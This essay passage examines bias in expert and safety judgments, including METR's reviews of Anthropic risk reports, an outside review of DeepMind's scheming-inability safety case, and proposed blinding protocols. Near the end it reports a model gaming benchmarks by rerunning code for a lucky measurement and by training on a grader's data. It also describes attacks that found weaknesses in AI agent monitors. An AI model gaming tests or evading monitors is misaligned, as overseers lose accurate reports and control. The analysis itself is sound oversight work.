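The organisers also asked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether outside evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

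Even a good crux can widen the disagreement between two honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and gives such a finding a 40% chance. This forecaster would go up to 26% if it happened and down to 16% if it did not. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, gives the finding a 10% chance, and would go up to 0.3% if it happened and down to 0.1% if it did not. Both are consistent, since each forecaster's two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current one. If the finding comes, both become more worried, but the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to almost 26.

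Although almost nobody changed their mind, the exercise ruled out some explanations for the dispute. The organisers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood or failed to engage with each other's arguments. Expectations for the years before 2030 explained only a small part of the gap. The groups were much closer when asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including lasting misery and large falls in population. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things could go wrong, and less about whether AI is dangerous at all.

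The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its forecasts without opponents, so the small changes may not be due to the debate. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, has a subtitle about exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration, which is a fair description. Kahneman had told Nuzzo that participants should assume they will not change anyone's mind completely. Outsiders may gain more than the participants, because they get dated forecasts from both sides and can later check whose were better.

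### Repeating the work

An outsider can repeat an analysis on the original data or repeat the whole study with new data. Repeating the analysis takes little work and catches mistakes. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on government debt and growth that influenced European budget policy. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce it for a class assignment. He found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries that Reinhart and Rogoff had meant to use, according to Nature. Correcting this and two other errors weakened the conclusions. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but have maintained that their overall conclusion holds.

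Economists and political scientists reran the analyses behind 110 papers from leading journals and could reproduce the published numbers for more than 85% of them. But about a quarter of the 110 contained coding errors, not counting trivial ones such as a broken file path. When the researchers varied the analyses in reasonable ways, about 70% of the results held up.

Success rates are lower when replications use new data. The first large test in psychology, in 2015, reproduced a little over a third of 100 studies. SCORE, a more recent project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered the social and behavioural sciences, from economics to education. Its teams retested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for about half of the papers, and the effects were typically less than half as large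 as the originals.

A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong. If a study only just reached the usual threshold for significance and its estimate was exactly right, an identical repeat would reach the threshold only half the time, because random error is as likely to push the result down as up. With twice as many participants, the repeat would succeed 79% of the time, which is why large projects generally use bigger samples. The smaller effects found in replications are therefore more informative than the failures. Honest errors would make some effects shrink and others grow, whereas selective reporting makes the published ones too large. Analysts or journals may be doing the selecting, and replication rates alone do not show which.

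People who replicate a study can also prefer a particular result. Some hope to confirm a famous finding, as Barnett seems to have done after he heard about Einstein and de Haas, and others would gain more attention by overturning one. Replication projects commonly address this by fixing the protocol in advance and asking the original researchers to comment on it, two steps borrowed from adversarial collaboration.

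### Auditors in Gujarat

Unlike most scientists who repeat each other's work, auditors usually depend for money on the firms they check. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the board.

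Inspectors who re-measured plants audited under the old system got very different readings from the auditors. According to La Nación's *Una lección para estimular auditorías honestas*, 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, compared with 18% of the inspectors', and 59% of the inspectors' readings were above it. Careless measurement would not produce such a tight cluster, because it would scatter readings on both sides of the limit. Some auditors had not taken the readings at all.

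Low fees help explain this. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from J-PAL, the research centre that ran the study, reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. That was too little to pay for proper measurements, so an honest auditor would have lost money on the job and then probably lost the client.

All 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted industrial regions took part. The researchers chose 233 at random for the new system, and the other 240 continued as before (MIT News, 2013). The new system changed several things at once.

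| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers and the board, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A common pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees | Fixed at 45,000 rupees |
| Re-measurement | None | A random 20% of readings, by engineering colleges |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Auditors knew that someone might re-measure their readings but not which ones or when. A 20% rate sounds low, but the risk grows quickly for an auditor who cheats often. If the selection is random, the chance that at least one of k false readings comes up for re-measurement is

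1 − 0.8^k

which is 49% for three false readings and 89% for ten.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Emissions at those plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, enough to move a median plant to about the 42nd percentile for emissions. The heaviest polluters cut the most. Once the board could learn which plants were far over the limit, their owners had more reason to clean up.

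The experiment cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Reporting might have become more honest just because 45,000 rupees covered real measurements and a small profit, whoever chose the auditor. Or re-measurement might have been enough without the common pool. Testing every combination of random assignment, central payment, re-measurement and the bonus would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each. That could have shown the average effect of each part, but not much about how the parts work together. They probably depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no checks could save money by inventing the numbers, and one who faces checks but still needs the plant's business has a reason to shade every reading that nobody is likely to repeat.

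The Gujarat auditors also differ from most of the people in the earlier experiments. Auditors who wrote down readings that nobody took were lying, whereas the forensic psychologists who favoured the side that had hired them seem to have believed their own scores. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that the way people pay for a judgment can corrupt it and that changing the terms can largely repair it, but such changes may affect a committed scientist's unconscious bias differently. Re-measurement would still expose the bias, but fear of being caught would not prevent it, because the scientist would not know it was there.

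### Which faults each method finds

Blinding and opposition find different faults. The table gives the likely result when each method works as its designers intend.

| Fault | Blind analysis | Critic with data and code | Opponent who helps design the test | Independent repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small choices that favour the wanted answer | Prevents it | Seldom finds it | Limits it, if the plan is fixed | Exposes it, with new data |
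| Coding slip with a plausible result | Misses it | Often finds it | Misses it | Exposes it, if someone writes new code |
| Faulty instrument | Misses it | Sometimes finds it | Sometimes finds it | Exposes it, with different equipment |
| Test that cannot answer the question | Misses it | Often finds it | Often prevents it | Repeats it |
| Invented readings | Misses it | Seldom finds it | Prevents it, if a neutral team collects the data | Exposes it |

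Blinding works best against analyses tuned to a preferred answer, which critics are least able to catch. Critics look for mistakes, and a tuned analysis may not contain any. To catch the bias in the AI agents' immigration reports, for example, a critic would have had to see the analyses that the agents tried and rejected. Human analysts rarely keep a record of the analyses they reject.

Outsiders are better than blind analysis when everyone on the team has overlooked the same problem, as with OPERA's loose cable. The Red Team Challenge's critics found limitations in an experimental manipulation that the authors had not noticed and that scrambling the data would not have revealed.

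A team can blind itself without showing its data to anyone else, but readers then have to trust that nobody looked early. Critics and replicators don't have to take the team's word for that, but they need access, and seven out of eight authors ERROR approached did not give it. In Gujarat, the board could insist on access to the plants, and the auditors could not refuse re-measurement.

Organisers can also have critics review a study before they know its results, as BABAR did with its internal reviewers and journals do with the referees of registered reports. The Red Team Challenge gave its critics a finished manuscript, as ERROR does. A critic who already knows the conclusion can look harder for errors if they dislike it than if they like it, and nobody could tell from their report.

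## How outsiders have reviewed AI companies' safety judgments

Like ERROR's critics, people who review an AI company's safety judgments usually receive a finished argument, already know its conclusion, and see only what the people they are checking agree to show them. In most cases the company has also picked the reviewers.

### From test results to a release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities and compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form of such promises: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have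 to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collects its evidence in a risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company plans to publish one every three to six months, and that those who can block a big advance in capabilities include its chief executive, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust it. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the 2026 version of the policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not show that the risk was acceptable.

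The same company therefore chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, writes the report and decides whether to release the model, and it loses sales if it delays the release. In November 2026 Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

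A preference can most easily influence a judgment when the tests stop giving a clear answer. By February 2026, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that those tests could no longer rule anything out, so Anthropic asked its staff instead.

### Sixteen members of staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model posed more than a very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

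1. Staff did not expect Opus 4.6 to be able to replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, even with modest improvements to the software and tools around it.
2. The model is therefore not close to automating AI research.
3. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best and serves as an early indicator for other fields, so the model is not close to automating dangerous research elsewhere either.
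4. The risk of catastrophe by this route is therefore very low.

Sixteen employees answered the survey behind the first step. Eleven picked the lowest of the fixed answers, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic then messaged each of the five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or thought less of the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

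That was not quite true, because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that an accurate summary would have listed one missing answer and fifteen people who, after the follow-ups, put the chance below 50%.

Anthropic may well have been right about all five, but it did not check whether any of the other eleven had also misread the question. This is a plain case of asymmetric scrutiny. If three of the eleven had imagined a harder threshold than the survey meant, their mistakes would have stayed in the result, while Anthropic corrected the mistakes that made the model look more capable. Because it followed up only on the worrying answers, its checks could lower the number of people who were worried but not raise it.

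METR was concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The answer options were a larger problem, which even impartial follow-ups could not have fixed. Someone who put the chance at 2% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. If all sixteen had privately thought it was 40%, the results would have been unanimous and reassuring, although nobody would call a 40% chance within three months very low.

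The survey's wording also leaned towards one answer. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its opening described it to employees as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. That description seems fair, though METR thought it might nudge people towards ruling the level out. The label above the key question was harder to defend, because it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

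METR graded each of its objections:

| Objection | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their own work poorly | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research | Significant |
| AI could speed up AI research dramatically without fully automating it | Significant |
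| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a reassuring one | Significant (original review only) |
| Individual follow-ups could bias the answers | Minor |
| The title and wording could bias the answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements | Minor (original review only) |

The fourth objection is to the argument itself, so it would hold even if the survey had been flawless. METR imagined AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Such systems would not replace every researcher, but they could still make progress much faster and create many of the same dangers.

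#### Inadequate evidence, accepted conclusion

METR judged that the evidence in the report was inadequate to show that the risk was very low, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because it also had its own measurements of the software tasks that Claude models could complete, and because the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also sent METR private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which supported the conclusion but was not enough without the outside evidence.

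Anthropic did not have the months of uneventful public use as evidence when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion, but not the way Anthropic reached it. A lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about other fields, because most of the AI research that Opus 4.6 might have automated happens inside companies.

The grades need careful reading for the same reason. METR reserved its worst grade, "critical", for flaws that made it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, and it gave no flaw that grade. It acknowledged that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and called some of the flaws critical if the answers were unsatisfactory. A weak argument for a conclusion METR already believed could therefore get a better grade than an equally weak argument for one it doubted.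 This makes sense if the grades are meant to measure danger, but METR's objections are a better guide to how well a company reasons.

### What Anthropic could have stopped

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. On 6 March 2026 Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement to the risk report, and the team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent its list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. It published them on 8 May, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

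The two versions of METR's review differ because Anthropic was expected to correct its report after seeing the criticism. The original review assesses the report as it stood, and the updated one assumes the corrections. The original raises a significant objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence, which concerns a miscounted answer. The updated review finds no fault there and mentions the error only in a footnote and an appendix. Showing a developer a draft review gets errors fixed, but most readers would not have learned of this one if METR had published only the updated version. METR recommends reading the original.

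In its first review of an Anthropic report, in October 2025, METR exchanged drafts with the company and obtained extra evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the review and the report went through several revisions. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own initiative, and again published separate assessments of an earlier and a later version (METR, 2026).

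Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information from the May review and, because the process was still a pilot, to veto publication of the whole document, but it did neither. METR was free to disclose any redactions and to tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report. The freedom to talk about the review matters because outsiders would have noticed if a review METR had mentioned never appeared. Without it, the public would see only the reviews that companies allowed to be published, much as a court sees only the blinded expert opinions that a party chose to keep.

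Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, who may soften a draft to make sure it can be published. METR still called the evidence inadequate, but outsiders can't know what it might have written without the veto. METR said at the time that it wanted companies in future reviews to have only a right to redact.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot, examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact parts of it or withdraw without any announcement. Unannounced withdrawal creates some of the same problem as a veto, because a company that expects a bad result can leave.

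### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how researchers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI reviewed a company's argument with almost no help from the company. Google DeepMind had published the argument, called a safety case, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

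DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer does not share. It argued that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also had situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. In DeepMind's tests, the model fell short on stealth or on situational awareness, and under this theory lacking either would be enough to rule out severe harm from scheming.

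Each reviewer began by reading the paper alone and listing concerns, which kept the first strong opinion from swaying the others. The team then worked out what the safety case was supposed to cover and brainstormed ways the model could cause harm. Two members checked every step of the argument for what safety engineers call defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work. Finally, the team built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

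Many of the reviewers' findings concern terms that DeepMind had left undefined. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was unclear whether "the AI model" included the tools and memory that people attach to a language model. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search.

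The most damaging finding was that one premise lacked the support DeepMind claimed for it. DeepMind reasoned that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It said "threat modelling and examples" supported this, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past.

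They also offered two counterexamples that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

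The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike counts by their definition, but one good counterexample is enough to show that the premise needs an argument. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents and that the theory concerns deliberate harm. That reply isn't very strong, because someone who wanted to cause an outage could submit the same faulty update and call it a mistake.

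The reviewers also raised a problem that would apply to any safety case based on inability. Situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth make a model more useful, so the developer is working to strengthen the same abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observation would show that the case no longer held.

Two of the reviewers used a formal theory of confirmation to weigh the test evidence, and reported that the exercise was valuable but its output was not directly useful. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do, which is partly why they found so much to criticise.

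With more access, the outside reviewers could have quickly answered several of their questions. They could not tell whether DeepMind had no formal analysis of hazards or had not published one, or whether anyone had used the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR learned from private correspondence that a survey respondent had not answered the question, which outsiders without that correspondence could not have discovered. But a careful reader can find a missing premise without special access. Anthropic had assumed without argument that AI research would be the first dangerous field to be automated, and DeepMind had likewise assumed that ordinary oversight works. Blind analysis would not have caught either assumption, because both were made before anyone had data.

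### Desks for six evaluators

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic and five other companies then signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators or auditors. It was harder to negotiate what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, Reuters reported in a story NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

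A day later Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

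Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named yet |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

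SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Until then, a favourable first-tier review deserves more caution than a favourable review from METR, because an unfavourable first-tier review might never be published.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, and that Anthropic compared its own to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little stricter than it is, because Anthropic chose METR and made the agreement voluntarily, while a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

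Outsiders can also attack a company's safeguards instead of reviewing its arguments. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found a number of weaknesses. The result of such an attack depends less on judgment than a verdict on a risk report does, because the monitor either catches the attack or doesn't. But a failed attack shows only that those particular people could not get through in the time they had.

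### Twice as fast, with the evidence removed

METR published three further assessments of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. On 20 October it reviewed the August risk report's section on the danger of misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings. Mowshowitz used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" for what appears to be his account of this review, though it would also fit the May review.

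On 5 November METR returned to automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious than the one in May, because a company that sets an early warning threshold is promising to notice when a model crosses it, even if no catastrophe is imminent.

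The warning also came late. The review appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, and METR was arguing that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If so, Anthropic made about as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in 32. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but had not when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The speed estimate comes from the longer companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3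 to 3 times the earlier pace.

#### Two versions of the same estimate

METR read both the public and private versions of the August report and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

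From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "about two" would have been a more honest description than "less than two", since nobody can measure research speed to within 2%. Anthropic's public wording left out doubts in both directions, including the company's view that the estimate was probably too high. But it stated firmly that the threshold had not been reached, even though the estimate was uncertain and close to it. A preference can do the most harm in close cases like this, as in the worked example with the employer.

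METR could check the public wording only because it had seen the private wording, and readers can't check METR's account in the same way. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk. METR disclosed this at the top of the study and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss worse, because readers could reasonably rely on METR's summary if the evidence were clear, but they need to see evidence that experts could interpret differently.

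Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that revealing what was driving the speed-up would have been commercially costly and would have given other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. He said that METR was completely independent and that many of its conclusions matched his own.

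The roadmap argument is good, but it also suits Anthropic, which would want to keep such information from competitors even if it posed no danger. Outsiders cannot tell how much was redacted for each reason. The redactions did not stop METR from publishing the unwelcome findings that Anthropic had understated its progress and had perhaps missed its own warning threshold. METR published them in the month when Anthropic planned to sell its shares.

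METR did the November study under an agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and McCandlish described it as separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators, so it does not show how the October terms will work. Those terms limit redactions to narrower categories, which include certain details of model architecture, but it isn't clear whether they would cover the causes of faster research. If they do not, METR's next report could contain much of what this one lacked.

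### Who can check the evaluators

METR pays for its work with donations and does not accept compensation for assessing risks. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR is therefore in a much better position than the auditors in Gujarat, whose clients chose them and paid them too little to do the job honestly.

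But the Gujarat reform also stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, and that has not happened in AI. The Reuters report cites experts who question the reviewers' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. Anthropic itself says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR could buy tokens with its donations, but only the companies could provide unreleased models, private risk reports and interviews with staff. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could offer that access to another reviewer next time.

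Personal contact may also influence reviewers. The forensic experts in Murrie's experiment shifted their scores after 15 minutes with a lawyer and a hint of future work. METR's six employees share offices with the people whose judgments they assess. They need that closeness to learn anything, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Rules against payment and share ownership do not stop reviewers from wanting to stay on good terms with people they see every day, or from hoping to be hired by them later.

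METR's published record is somewhat reassuring. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and said in November that the company's public account of the acceleration was too low. Both times, however, it accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low. An honest reviewer would report this if the risk was low, but so would a reviewer who felt free to criticise the reasoning but was reluctant to challenge the conclusion. Outsiders could more easily tell which was the case if they could see the evidence.

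In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because their claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She thinks outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Publication would let other companies copy safety practices that work and let scientists with no stake in the industry join the argument. Readers could also see which evaluators are competent, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

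McCandlish and Cotra disagree less than they seem to. Most of Cotra's examples concern safety practices, such as how a company monitors its models, and everyone benefits when competitors learn about those. McCandlish's objection concerns the methods that make research faster, and sharing those could do harm. But outsiders need evidence about exactly those methods to judge how quickly the danger is growing. Cotra concedes that some redactions for trade secrets are unavoidable, and that private sharing between companies has proved very difficult.

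A second evaluator with the same access could examine the hidden evidence without publishing it and report its own estimate before seeing METR's. Readers would still have to trust both evaluators, but they would learn whether the two had interpreted the same evidence the same way. The drawback is that one more organisation would have to keep the company's secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

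## Whether an AI safety judgment can be made blind

Withholding METR's estimate from a second evaluator would be a small blinding measure, and others could be used at earlier stages of a safety judgment. Evaluators already use some of these, at least in part. People who study AI audits have proposed others, and the rest are inferences from medicine, physics and the courts.

| Stage | What to hide, and from whom | Status |
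|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | The new model's results, from the people who draw the line | Partly practised |
| Scoring transcripts | Which model produced them, from the graders | Inferred from medical trials |
| Improving the test set-up | How the score stands against the threshold, from the engineers | Inferred from physics |
| Asking staff | Which answer permits release, from the staff | Partly proposed by METR |
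| Outside review | The developer's own view of the risk, from the reviewer | Proposed by the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case |
| Paying for the review | Who is paying, from the reviewer | Inferred from Robertson's blind expertise |

### What each stage could hide

Companies publish capability thresholds before they test a new model, so they already set the thresholds without seeing the results, although vague wording can leave room to shift them later.

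A clock or a program can score some tests, but somebody has to judge whether a transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did, shows sound research or a workable plan for an attack. If graders know that a transcript comes from the new model and that a high score would delay its release, that knowledge could bias their judgment, just as knowing which wound got the new dressing could bias a nurse's. Removing the model's name and mixing in transcripts from older models would help, as judging wounds from unlabelled photographs does.

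Engineers also have to find out how much a model can do with good software around it, and they normally watch the score while they try. Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, made one program run 190 times faster with the standard software and 427 times faster with experimental software. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of work and a 300-fold speed-up with forty hours. Changing the software therefore moved Opus 4.6 from just below the eight-hour threshold to well above the forty-hour threshold.

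A secret multiplier could hide whether a result had crossed those lines, much as a hidden offset conceals a result in physics. If the multiplier were 3, the engineers would see 570 and then 1,281. They would know that the experimental software had more than doubled the speed-up, but not whether either figure had crossed a line. The multiplier would have to come from a wide range, since engineers have a rough idea of how well a new model performs. Nobody could be allowed to run an older model with a published score through the same multiplier, because dividing the multiplied score by the published one would reveal the multiplier.

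An engineer who wanted a low score could still reject any change that raised it. But a test for dangerous abilities should report the best result that any set-up achieves. The engineer can then choose only when to stop trying, and fixing the amount of effort in advance removes that choice too.

For staff surveys, METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option such as "less than 1%" or a field for any percentage. Neutral wording hides little from employees who know the company's safety policy. A more thorough method, again inferred from medical trials, would be to have staff work for a week with an assistant that could be either the new model or the old one, and rate it before learning which it was.

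Such ratings would help with the evidence that now carries most weight. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgment after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic held the conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model and acknowledged that the basis for it was hard to show to outsiders.

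The payer's identity is the hardest thing to hide. A lawyer can send an expert a file through an intermediary, but METR cannot examine Anthropic's internal systems without knowing whose they are. Only graders who see nothing but transcripts could work without learning which company had hired them. For everyone else, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes weakening the payer's influence through standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have a stake in the demand for audits.

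### One protocol, from the tests to publication

These measures could be combined into one procedure. Several steps have precedents or named advocates, but the combination is an inference and has no track record.

1. Before anyone has results from the new model, the evaluators write down the tests, the thresholds, the number of runs, the effort they will spend on the set-up, and the rule for stopping. They give a dated copy to an outsider.
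2. A custodian, who will not score anything, collects transcripts from the new model and older ones, removes names and other giveaways, and shuffles them.
3. Graders score the transcripts against written criteria. The custodian includes some transcripts twice to see how consistent the graders are.
4. The evaluators apply the same checks and follow-up questions to every result, or to a random sample if time is short.
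5. The outside reviewer writes down an estimate of the risk before reading the developer's.
6. The custodian reveals the labels and any secret multiplier in front of the evaluators, the company and at least one outside witness.
7. The company publishes the blind result, every later change, and the reason for each change.

Fixing the number of runs in advance matters more as AI agents do more of the testing themselves. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview had finished making a program faster and then ran about 160 more experiments, repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. An agent that ran a safety test this way would report its most favorable result instead of a typical one.

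It is easy to neglect even-handed checking when there are good reasons to check one side. Anthropic used software to check every transcript from its automated research tests for cheating, refusals and broken tools, and people also reviewed every trial with a maximum score. They had good reason to review these trials, because Mythos Preview had cheated in two new ways, one of which was to find the data that the grader would use and train a forecasting model on them. But if people examine only the high scores, their checks can lower the result and never raise it. They could also examine an equal number of low-scoring trials, with the scores hidden, and look for faults that gave the model no fair chance.

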